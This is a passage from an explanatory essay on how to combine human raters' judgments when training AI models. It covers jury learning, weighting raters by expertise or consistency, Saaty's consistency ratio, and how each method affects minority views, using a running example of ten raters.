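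The jury learning system was trained on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 raters had scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. A standard model, which makes one prediction for everybody, missed individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average. Adding the raters' group memberships reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. Group membership accounted for only about a third of the improvement, which is good evidence for modelling individuals rather than treating a demographic group as having one opinion. The standard model was also much less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

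Gordon and colleagues then asked volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The sixteen usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original data, and their verdicts differed from the standard model's on about 14% of comments. These differences tended to occur on the comments raters disagreed about most. Some may be due to the more accurate model rather than the juries' composition, because the comparison changed both at once.

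A jury still averages its members' judgments, so a group with three seats out of twelve can shift the result but seldom determines it. The advantage is that somebody has to decide openly how many seats each group gets. The system can also search for the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict. If the ten raters voted on candour against autonomy, replacing three of the seven in the majority with people who share the minority's view would reverse the result.

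The result then depends on who picks the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group, or select racist jurors and get a racist model. They recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let the people affected challenge it. Without such a rule, the developer decides how much influence a minority has in jury learning.

### Grouping raters by agreement

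A middle option is to give each group of like-minded raters its own head. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) form the groups from the labels alone, so they need no personal information beyond an anonymous ID. They measure how closely each pair of raters agrees on the items both labelled. A standard clustering algorithm then groups raters who agree, usually into three groups. Each group takes a majority vote on each item, and the model learns one head per group.

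The study used 40 datasets in 18 languages, mostly African, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Fifteen of the datasets had enough raters for grouping to make a difference. On eleven of those, using one head per group of raters beat using one head per rater. The average F1 score rose from 57 to 64, compared with 53 for a model trained on majority labels. More than four-fifths of the gain over individual heads came from three sentiment datasets, so the typical benefit is much smaller than the averages suggest. Grouping probably helps because it pools labels from raters who supplied few. In the Nigerian Pidgin dataset, for example, one of the eleven raters supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676.

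These scores, too, measure how well the system reproduces the majority's label, and the final answer is again a majority vote, this time among the groups. The result can therefore depend on how the algorithm groups the raters. Sorting the ten raters into two groups would separate the seven from the three, and the vote would be tied at one each. Belay and colleagues prefer an odd number of groups, to avoid ties. With three groups, the algorithm would have to divide one of the camps. If it divided the seven, the majority would win by two groups to one, but if it divided the three, the minority would win by the same margin. Belay and colleagues set the number of groups mainly by the smallest number of labels that any item received, which is unrelated to how many distinct views the raters hold.

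### What complete views cost

All of these methods need many answers from each person. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tested their system on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that 82 raters had labelled for emotions. Twenty-nine of the raters supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels each, and six of them fewer than 100. Because each emotion was rare, some heads had no positive examples to learn from. The system beat the standard model on only two of six emotions. With only the 53 raters who had more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, although most of the differences were within the normal variation between runs. Leaving out people with few labels is technically easy, but it excludes their views, whatever they are. Some datasets also have more than 8,000 raters, too many to give each a head.

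Small groups have a further problem. When jury learning has little data on a person, it also relies on data from raters who seem similar, so it may make an unusual view look like a common one. The test data included only 54 Hispanic conservative men among more than 11,000 raters. The system does not fill a seat if the dataset has too few people with the requested combination of identities, and for this reason the researchers had to drop an average of 4% of the seats that moderators requested.

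A model that can predict how a named person would judge hate speech contains information that person may not want to share. Juries that represent minorities well may also depend on details such as sexual orientation, and Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers could recover these by matching the data with other records. They suggest telling raters about the risk and exploring differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about an individual. The noise would probably harm predictions for small groups most, because they have the least data to average it out.

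## Weighting raters by expertise

Most of the methods described so far give every rater the same influence, which wastes information when some raters know more than others. If a chatbot explains how two medicines interact, a pharmacist can judge the explanation better than an office worker can, and a developer who counts their ratings equally will train the model on more mistakes.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give an example with five people who answer a yes-or-no question independently. Two of them are right 90% of the time and the other three 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, so the group would do better to rely on just one of its two best members. Giving the two best members three votes each and the others one each raises the group's accuracy to 92.7%. The two best members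 then decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

### The log-odds weight

If a rater is right with probability p, the best weight for that rater's vote is the logarithm of the odds of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes is right more often, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) recount in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. The formula follows from the way independent evidence adds up. Suppose responses A and B start out equally likely to be the better one. A rater who is right 90% of the time picks A nine times as often when A is better as when B is better, so a vote for A from that rater multiplies the odds on A by 9. A vote from a rater who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each vote then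 adds a fixed amount:

| Chance of being right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −0.85 |

A rater who is right half the time gets no weight, because their votes are no more accurate than random guesses. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. This makes sense for a factual question with two possible answers, since reversing that rater's vote usually gives the right one.

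A rater's weight doesn't depend on the other raters, but their power over the outcome depends on everyone's weights. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The third person's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two, so that person decides everything. If the first person improves from 55% to 65%, any two people can outvote the remaining one, and the best rule is a simple majority. Underestimating one person's accuracy by ten points can therefore give someone else all the power.

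A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of answering all 20 questions on a test correctly, and the log-odds rule would then give that rater infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a more cautious weight for small samples, the observed share of correct answers minus one half. This weight stays finite, but it gives outstanding raters too little influence. Five people who are right 60% of the time can outvote one who is right 99% of the time, whereas the log-odds rule would require twelve.

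The proof also requires raters' errors to be independent. If several raters learned the same mistake from the same textbook, their judgments are not separate evidence, but the formula counts them as if they were. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping such raters into blocs and treating each bloc as a single voter.

For value judgments, the proof's most important condition is that the raters share the same objectives. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) wrote about people "with identical objectives" who differ in their ability to find the right course of action. Their paper *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations* likewise assumes that the experts share a system of norms. The seven raters who put candour first and the three who put autonomy first do not have identical objectives, so the proof doesn't cover them.

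### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Developers seldom know how often a rater is right, because checking would take the very answers they hired the raters to supply. Dawid and Skene (1979) offered a way round this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which dealt with errors in patients' medical records. Their method estimates the true answers and the raters' error rates together:

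1. Guess the true answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each rater says "yes" when the answer is yes and when it is no.
3. Use these error rates to work out new probabilities for the true answers, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If a rater is equally likely to err in either direction, the weight in step 3 is the log-odds weight. The procedure doesn't check the guesses against known correct answers. It works because accurate raters tend to agree with one another more than inaccurate raters do.

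This can help when each item has a correct answer, as a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) shows. Twelve simulated raters judged whether 1,500 products on shop receipts belonged in a given category. Five were experts who were right 85–97% of the time, five were mediocre raters who were right 58–72% of the time, and two were adversarial raters who were right 35–50% of the time. Each item received three, five or seven votes. Over 60 runs, the Dawid–Skene method's accuracy in recovering the true labels was six to seven percentage points higher than majority vote's. Without the adversarial raters, the gain was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

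The better labels also produced better models. With three votes per item, the most accurate type of classifier had an F1 score of 95.6 when trained on majority labels, 97.3 on Dawid–Skene labels and 99.7 on the true labels.

Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler rule from a working price-statistics system. Each rater's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 when they agree with the weighted vote, up to a maximum of 2, and falls by 0.1 when they disagree. The rule barely improved on majority vote. Anyone who agrees more often than not drifts up to the maximum, so the mediocre raters ended with the same typical weight as the experts.

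### When the consensus stands in for the truth

On a question of values, the inferred truth is usually just what most raters think. Similarly, Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no correct choice exists, "correct" can mean whatever an infinitely large population would choose by majority vote. This definition is reasonable for predicting a referendum, but it makes every dissenter incompetent.

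Suppose a developer measures reliability as agreement with the consensus over many questions. Seven majority raters each agree with the consensus 90% of the time and get a weight of +2.20, while three dissenters each agree 30% of the time and get −0.85. When the ten choose between candour and autonomy, the seven give candour 15.4 points. The three vote for autonomy, but their negative weights turn those votes into another 2.5 points for candour.

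In a closer vote, dissenters can make a response lose by voting for it, which is absurd. Suppose four raters in the majority camp choose response A, three choose response B, and all three dissenters choose A. Seven of the ten raters prefer A, but B wins by 9.1 points to 8.8. A gets 8.8 points from its four majority-camp supporters, while B gets 6.6 from its own supporters and 2.5 from the dissenters' reversed votes. If the dissenters had not voted, A would have won. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose as a basic guarantee that giving one's preferences to an AI system should never lead to a worse result for oneself, and reversed votes break that guarantee.

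Many developers would be unwilling to reverse anyone's vote and would reduce the dissenters' weight instead. If each of the three dissenters counts half as much as each of the other seven raters, the arithmetic average of the ten raters' priorities moves from 0.45 for candour, 0.30 for kindness and 0.25 for autonomy to about 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19. The geometric average with the same weights is 0.50, 0.34 and 0.16. With either average, autonomy, the dissenters' favourite value, loses about a quarter of the weight it had kept after they were outvoted.

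Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested this kind of loss in *NUTMEG*. They simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. The two groups held opposite views on "divisive" items. As the share of divisive items rose, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related methods still recovered the majority's view accurately but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's. A project manager who looked only at the reliability scores could conclude that the minority raters were careless.

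The NUTMEG method estimates a separate true answer for each group and scores raters against their own group's answer. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their real competence, compared with 0.58 for a standard method called MACE. But using it requires knowing each rater's group and having plenty of labels from small groups. With a minority of 30%, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's views, but with a minority of 10%, even fifteen were not. It also assumes that each group has one correct answer, so it can still lose minority views within a group. On real data, models trained on its labels predicted groups' ratings of politeness better than models trained on ordinary labels, but did no better on offensiveness.

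Developers also use agreement scores to decide which raters to remove. Munir and colleagues point out that removing people who disagree raises the standard measures of data quality, so a project can score better on them by becoming less representative. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether such filters catch people who aren't trying, using two datasets with known spammers. One had ratings of harmful language by 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers.

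The filters often removed honest dissenters instead of spammers. Most spammers answered much like everybody else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than click at random. A rater who always answers "no" will often agree with the consensus if "no" is the usual answer. On the survey, no filter identified spammers more accurately than assuming there were none. Fleisig and colleagues found that removing fewer than 5% of raters was the safest setting, and that all the filters eventually pushed the average answer away from the genuine raters' average. Attention checks and records of time spent don't depend on agreement, so they are probably a fairer way to look for spam in value judgments.

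### Letting the group set the weights

Decision analysts usually ask people for the weights. Forman and Peniwati describe Saaty's proposal to apply the analytic hierarchy process to the group's own members. Someone compares the members on factors such as expertise, experience, previous performance, persuasive ability and effort, and the method turns these comparisons into a weight for each member. The group then takes a weighted average of the members' judgments or priorities.

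Several of these factors suit a management team better than a panel of raters. Persuasive ability may matter in a meeting, but raters usually work alone, and persuasive people aren't necessarily wise. The larger difficulty is deciding who makes the comparisons. Forman and Peniwati note that the group may not agree on one person to do it. If the members do it themselves, they need weights for combining their opinions about the weights, and so on. They can avoid this regress by giving everybody equal weight at that stage.

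Ramanathan and Ganesh proposed a neater way to stop the regress. Each member divides one unit of weight among all the members. The answers form the columns of a square table, M, and the group looks for a set of weights, w, that satisfies

w = Mw

Each member's weight is the average of the weights that members assign to them, with each member's assignment counted in proportion to that member's own weight. The group can find these weights, w, by starting with equal weights, computing the averages, using them as the next weights, and repeating until the weights settle. The solution is an eigenvector of the table of assigned weights, so this is called the eigenvector method.

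Forman and Peniwati object that the method gives each person the same influence over how much each rater counts as over the decision itself, yet someone who is excellent at judging manuscripts may be poor at judging other people's judgment. They consider the method reasonable only when the group is willing to assume that the two abilities go together.

Weighting raters by their judgments of each other's expertise can also reduce a minority's influence without anybody deciding that the minority should count for less. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's competence by how often they expect to agree with that expert. Suppose the ten raters do something similar, and each gives everybody in their own camp, including themselves, twice as much weight as anybody in the other camp. Although both camps favour their own members equally, the eigenvector method raises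 the majority's share of the total weight from 70% to 75%. The arithmetic result becomes 0.48 for candour, 0.30 for kindness and 0.22 for autonomy. This effect is smaller than that of halving the minority's weight outright.

### Whether anyone is an expert on values

Unequal weights would be easier to defend if some people were right about values more often than others. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether they are. In his 1972 paper *Moral Experts*, Peter Singer argued that they are. Forming a sound moral view requires relevant facts, clear concepts, valid reasoning and time to think, and Singer argued that people trained in moral argument who can work on such questions full time have an advantage in all of these. If so, it is odd to give them the same weight as a contractor who has two minutes for each prompt.

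The evidence on whether training helps is discouraging. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order influenced the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups'. Singer's defenders can reply that experts in every field have biases, and that philosophers could still reason better overall despite a weakness on hypothetical puzzles.

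Sarah McGrath's 2011 paper *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* raises a deeper problem. People can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but they have no comparable independent check on a supposed moral expert. They can only compare the expert's verdicts with their own moral views, or with those of other people whose reliability is equally in question. Anyone can notice that a person has the facts wrong or contradicts themselves, which helps expose bad reasoners. But that doesn't show whether a careful person who puts candour first is more reliable than a careful person who puts autonomy first.

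Others doubt that expertise would settle the matter even if everybody could recognise it. Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people should aim to understand why an act is right, and that taking an expert's word for it doesn't give them that understanding. David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. Even if a panel of ethicists had excellent judgment, users who never agreed to defer to it could reasonably object if it chose the values of a chatbot they rely on.

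McGrath's objection is the most damaging to the log-odds weight, because the formula needs a value for p, the probability that a rater is right. Nobody can estimate p for judgments about candour and autonomy without first deciding how much candour and autonomy matter. A developer who accepts that moral experts exist may therefore still have no way to work out their weights.

Singer's points about facts and reasoning still hold despite this objection, and a developer can act on them without weighting anyone's values. A literary agent can generally tell better than most raters whether the novel is weak and how many first novelists earn a living. The developer could show the agent's assessment to all ten raters before they judge the response. Some might change their priorities once they knew the odds, and any remaining disagreement would be more clearly about values.

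### The people a statement targets

Another argument for unequal weights is based on raters' experience instead of their training. Muslims may be better placed to judge whether a post insults Muslims, but they may be a small fraction of the people labelling it, so a majority vote would mostly reflect what outsiders think. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) presents a system that predicts how individual raters would score a text and which group the text targets, then combines the two to estimate how members of that group would rate it. The system was 22% better than a baseline at predicting individual ratings and 33% better at predicting how much raters would differ. Questions about raters' experiences online could replace much of the demographic information, which makes the approach less intrusive.

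Later projects built this idea into their data collection. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), 828 raters from inside and outside eight groups, among them Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people, scored posts from 1 to 5 on whether they would be toxic to the group they targeted. The raters were therefore predicting how other people would react, and such a prediction can be right or wrong. Members of the targeted group probably predict these reactions better, so the case for log-odds weights applies to them much as it does to a pharmacist.

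If one group member is right 90% of the time and outsiders are right 60% of the time, the member's vote outweighs those of five outsiders but not six. Nine outsiders in a panel of ten could therefore outvote the member. But the outsiders are likely to miss the same coded insult for the same reason, so their votes are not independent and the formula gives them too much weight.

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) distinguishes knowledge from values in an experiment it describes on ambiguous posts. A post is included only if somebody with direct experience of the targeted group would plausibly interpret it differently, "not merely more sensitively". A rater who recognises a coded insult that the others miss has knowledge they lack, while a rater who understands the post as they do but thinks the insult matters more differs from them in values.

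Members of a target group also disagree among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) objects that even comparing insiders with outsiders treats all insiders as if they understood and experienced hate in the same way. It studies reclaimed language, meaning slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and hypothesises that agreement about such text is low within communities. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of gender-based abuse from Africa and the Levant, recruited native speakers through civil-society organisations working in the regions. Each language had two raters, and an expert settled their disagreements. This brings in local knowledge that outsiders lack, but when the raters disagree, the expert's judgment alone becomes the label.

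There are also reasons other than expertise to give a group's views more weight. Bachmann and colleagues observe that treating every voter equally rules out weights, although people whom a system affects more may deserve more consideration. That argument depends on what people stand to lose, so it doesn't require them to be right more often. It can also apply to questions where expertise cannot, such as how much offence a chatbot should be allowed to cause.

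The two kinds of argument can justify opposite changes to the same raters' weights. Suppose the three raters who put autonomy first have all left jobs to write. A developer who measures reliability by agreement might halve their weight, which gives candour 0.51 and autonomy 0.19. A developer who values their experience might double it, which gives candour 0.37 and autonomy 0.33. Bachmann and colleagues argue that decisions about weights should be democratic, and suggest a deliberative council with expert advisers. The council would still need a rule for combining its members' votes, and equal weights are the obvious starting point.

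## Weighting raters by consistency

A developer could instead weight raters by consistency, meaning how well each rater's answers agree with each other. This looks fairer than rewarding agreement with the consensus, because a dissenter can be consistent. None of the ten raters in the running example contradicts themselves, so weighting by consistency would give them all equal influence.

Some AI researchers instead use "consistency" to mean agreement between raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) computes a "consistency weight" for each comparison from how strongly reliable raters agree with one another. A unanimous vote gets a weight of 1, while a seven-to-three split among equally reliable raters gets about 0.12 before some rescaling, so comparisons that divide raters have less influence on training. OpenAI also screened for agreement when it hired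 raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI treated agreeing with the designers less than 75% of the time as a soft reason for rejection. Either rule could reduce the influence of a rater who consistently holds a minority view.

### Saaty's consistency ratio

Saaty's test looks for contradictions within one rater's comparisons. Suppose a new rater puts candour at 2 against kindness, and kindness at 3 against autonomy. Candour should then be 6 against autonomy, but the rater answers 1. Pet-Edwards, Armacost and Nayani (1996), in *Exploratory Analysis of Mean Group Random Indices and Consistency*, set out how the method turns such a contradiction into a number:

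1. Find the largest eigenvalue of the rater's table. Multiplying a consistent table by the rater's weights gives the same weights n times over, where n is the number of values, so the largest eigenvalue is n. Contradictions make it larger. For three values it equals 1 + t + 1/t, where t is the cube root of the implied answer divided by the actual one. Here t is the cube root of 6, or 1.82, and the eigenvalue is 3.37.
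2. Subtract n and divide by n − 1. The result, 0.18, is the consistency index.
3. Divide by the random index, which is the average consistency index of tables filled with random answers. Saaty's figure for three values is 0.58, so the consistency ratio is 0.32.

A ratio of 0 means no contradictions, and a ratio of 1 means as many as random answers would produce. The usual limit is 0.1, though Saaty later recommended about 0.05 for three values and 0.08 for four. A rater whose ratio is above the limit should review their answers. The test is fairly lenient. If the rater had answered 3 instead of 6, the ratio would have been just under 0.05.

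Saaty's consistency ratio can penalise raters for holding strong views. A rater who thinks candour is five times as important as kindness, and kindness five times as important as autonomy, would have to rate candour 25 times as important as autonomy to be consistent. Saaty's scale stops at 9, and answering 9 gives a ratio of 0.10, just over the usual limit and twice the stricter one. The rater fails the test because of the scale, even though their views don't contradict each other.

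A strict limit can also remove a lot of data. For *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, ten pairs of law students trained by an expert each chose and compared criteria for deciding two kinds of legal question. The researchers still discarded 12 of the 20 resulting sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent, and they did not count the two reasons separately. If the discarded sets reflected different priorities from the rest, the final dataset would not show it.

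Passing the test is weak evidence that a rater's judgment is good. Comparion's *Inconsistency Ratio*, a help page for software that applies Saaty's method, warns that some people are "perfectly consistent but consistently wrong". It compares the ratio to body temperature, because a high fever is a sign of illness but a normal reading doesn't prove that someone is well.

### Asking again

Most people who rate chatbots never fill in one of Saaty's tables, but a developer can still check their consistency by repeating a question later (a test-retest check) or by asking it in different words (a framing check).

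Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, recommend checking raters against themselves instead of against an expert, because a rater and an expert may legitimately prefer different responses. In their model, a rater either considers a comparison carefully or picks at random. If a careful rater always gives the same answer, then when a rater judges the same comparison twice, the two answers match whenever the rater was careful both times, and half the time otherwise.

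The raters in the experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same side again in 68% of their 75 repeated comparisons. Under these assumptions, they were careful only 60% of the time. This estimate is probably too low, because a person who barely prefers one response may honestly choose the other three days later. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences, which gave cleaner data but left out the raters' milder views.

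### Inconsistency in two public datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They studied PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 raters score the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

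By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The PRISM figures are hard to interpret because the researchers matched prompts, and two different responses to the same prompt may deserve different scores. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the responses differed. A robustness check on 43,933 PRISM pairs found a rate of 55%.

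In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand into four types:

| Type of response | Example, with one rater's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion behind the score | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude or down-weight |
| Constructed preference: an opinion formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
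| Measurement artefact: confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply that agrees with a political statement: 63, 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The non-attitudes came from greetings, thanks and factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases concerned values, and none of those was a non-attitude, so the results give little reason to think people answer questions about values without having a view. The sorting is also somewhat circular, because the researchers assigned types partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

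The framing check used seven pairs of PluriHarms prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words, and a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt worse than the other, and 8% of the time a rater scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

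Even here, some of the inconsistency may be a reasonable reaction to the wording. Raters as a group scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, so many of them may have seen a real difference. Neither check can detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else.

### Why strict raters look consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues used a third measure to compare raters across PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A result near 1 means the rater's scores on the theme are about as scattered as a random selection of their scores.

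This inconsistency ratio correlated at −0.65 with the rater's average harm score. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively, so treating all raters alike makes the result too lenient.

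This measure alone doesn't support the conclusion, because it doesn't involve repeated questions. A theme contains different prompts, some worse than others, and a discerning rater should give them different scores. Suppose two raters both give 0 to five harmless prompts. On five prompts about animal cruelty, from mildest to worst, the strict rater gives 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while the lenient rater gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Neither rater contradicts themselves, but the strict one has an inconsistency ratio of about 0.01 and the lenient one about 0.7.

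A strict rater has little room to vary near the top of the scale. Dividing by each rater's overall variance doesn't correct for this, because that variance includes the zeros for harmless prompts. Some of the correlation may reflect how harmful people find the prompts rather than how reliably they judge them. Repeating the same prompts to strict and lenient raters would be a better test.

The 18.6% figure also needs careful interpretation. In simulated panels of five raters, 17 verdicts flipped when the researchers drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. Close verdicts will sometimes flip whenever the pool of raters changes, so consistency probably doesn't explain all of the flips.

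In a statistical model of 97 PluriHarms raters, race, gender, age, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. A consistency filter would therefore be unlikely to remove one demographic group, but it could still remove people with one opinion. If lenient raters score worse on consistency, a filter makes the panel stricter while leaving its demographics almost unchanged, and a developer who checked only the demographics would not notice.

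Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters this way would produce a better reward model.

### Changed minds and hard choices

Inconsistency on a repeated question can also have a legitimate cause. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same choice changed 6–20% of the time on average. The other participants dropped out or failed attention checks, so a typical group of raters may change their answers more often.

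People changed their answers more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. People who considered more factors or took longer to answer also changed their answers more often. A developer who rewarded consistency would therefore tend to favour quick raters with simple rules. A rater who always chooses the patient with more children is consistent, but hasn't necessarily thought harder about who should get the kidney.

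Keswani and colleagues also found that some people relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear pattern. The researchers argue that a system should account for changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but that choices alone don't show which caused a change.

A rater's second answer may be better than the first. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts again, including some on which they had strongly disagreed. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. A test-retest check would have counted against both annotators, even though they now agreed more closely with each other.

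Mixed values can have a similar effect. A rater who cares almost equally about candour and kindness might choose the blunt reply to the novelist on Monday and the tactful one on Thursday. Over many repetitions, a nearly even split would accurately reflect that rater's priorities.

### When the group's table looks consistent

A low consistency ratio for a group's pooled judgments doesn't mean that the members agree. The ten raters' pooled table has a ratio of 0 even though they split into two opposed camps. *Homogeneity and Choice Aggregation in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (von Solms, 2009) gives another example, in which two judges hold exactly reversed views and their pooled ratio is also 0.

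A group can have a low consistency ratio even when its individual members are inconsistent. Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2014) give an example in *Boundary properties of the inconsistency of pairwise comparisons in group decisions*, applied here to the three values. One person rates autonomy at 9 against kindness, kindness at 9 against candour, and candour at 9 against autonomy, which is circular. A second person gives the reverse of every answer. Each has a consistency ratio of about 6, far worse than random, but the geometric mean of their answers is 1 on every comparison, so the pooled ratio is 0. Brunelli and Fedrizzi also proved that the group's consistency index is never higher than the weighted average of its members' indices, and they advise against using the group's index to judge the members.

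Larger groups pass the consistency test more easily. Pet-Edwards and colleagues simulated people who answered at random. With ten people and three values, the average group index was 0.044, which gives a ratio of 0.08 and passes the usual limit. With twenty people, the ratio was 0.04, which also passes the stricter limit. *An experiment on the consistency of aggregated comparison matrices in AHP* (2006), another simulation study, found that pooling guarantees an acceptable ratio once the group is large enough, however inconsistent its members are, and concluded that large groups need not worry about group consistency. But if every large group passes, a developer can't learn anything about the raters from the result.

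Saaty's compatibility index is more useful for finding conflict, because it compares two tables directly. It is the average, over every cell, including the reverse comparisons and the diagonal, of one person's ratio divided by the other's. Identical tables score 1, and the recommended limit is 1.10. Von Solms's two opposed judges score 5.82, and a member of the seven compared with a member of the three scores 5.71. Against the pooled table, each of the seven scores 1.21 and each of the three scores 2.55, so the group result fits the minority much worse. The limit is too strict to be much use. Von Solms found that 17 of 18 managers from one company exceeded it when compared with their own group's result.

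### Dropping, down-weighting or re-asking

Suppose one of the three dissenters enters the last comparison the wrong way round, putting kindness at 2 against autonomy instead of 1/2. The rater's consistency ratio rises from 0 to 0.19, which is over the limit. The arithmetic average of the group's priorities then depends on what the developer does:

| Response to the slip | Candour | Kindness | Autonomy |
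|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rater at full weight | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Halve the rater's weight | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Drop the rater | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Ask again, and the rater corrects the slip | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Dropping the rater harms the dissenting group most, since it loses a third of its members over one mistake. If one of the seven had made the mistake, dropping that person would have lowered candour only from 0.45 to 0.43. Applying the same rule to everyone can therefore harm a small group more than a large one.

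Down-weighting does less damage, but it requires a good estimate of each rater's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's share of the training loss by a reliability score, and say that 15 to 20 repeated questions per rater are enough for a reliable estimate. But with 20 repeats, a rater who gives the same answer 75% of the time in the long run could easily score from 55% to 95%. That is precise enough to identify many people who click at random, but not to set finely graded weights.

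Of these options, only re-asking can recover the rater's actual view. It need not be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the questions in a $5,000 project would add $250. With Saaty's method, software can flag conflicting answers immediately, and *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj) proposes correcting them while the person is still answering. The developer should let the rater decide which answer to change, if any, and should not show them the group's result. Otherwise the rater may adjust the numbers until they pass the consistency check, or move towards the majority.

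Paying for consistency creates a similar problem. Liu and colleagues propose contracts that tie raters' pay to how well they do on consistency checks. A rater could earn the bonus by always choosing the longer response, which takes little effort and is perfectly repeatable.

Developers who use a public dataset usually can't go back to its raters, but they can remove questions that nearly everyone answers inconsistently, such as requests to score a greeting. That reduces noise without taking away anyone's say on questions about values.

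## Guaranteeing groups a share of the result

A dissenting group can be well informed and consistent and still be outvoted. Different averaging methods give the group more or less influence, but none guarantees it a share of the result. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argued in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single averaged reward model cannot fully serve people who want different things, and that developers need a rule that protects the worst-off group.

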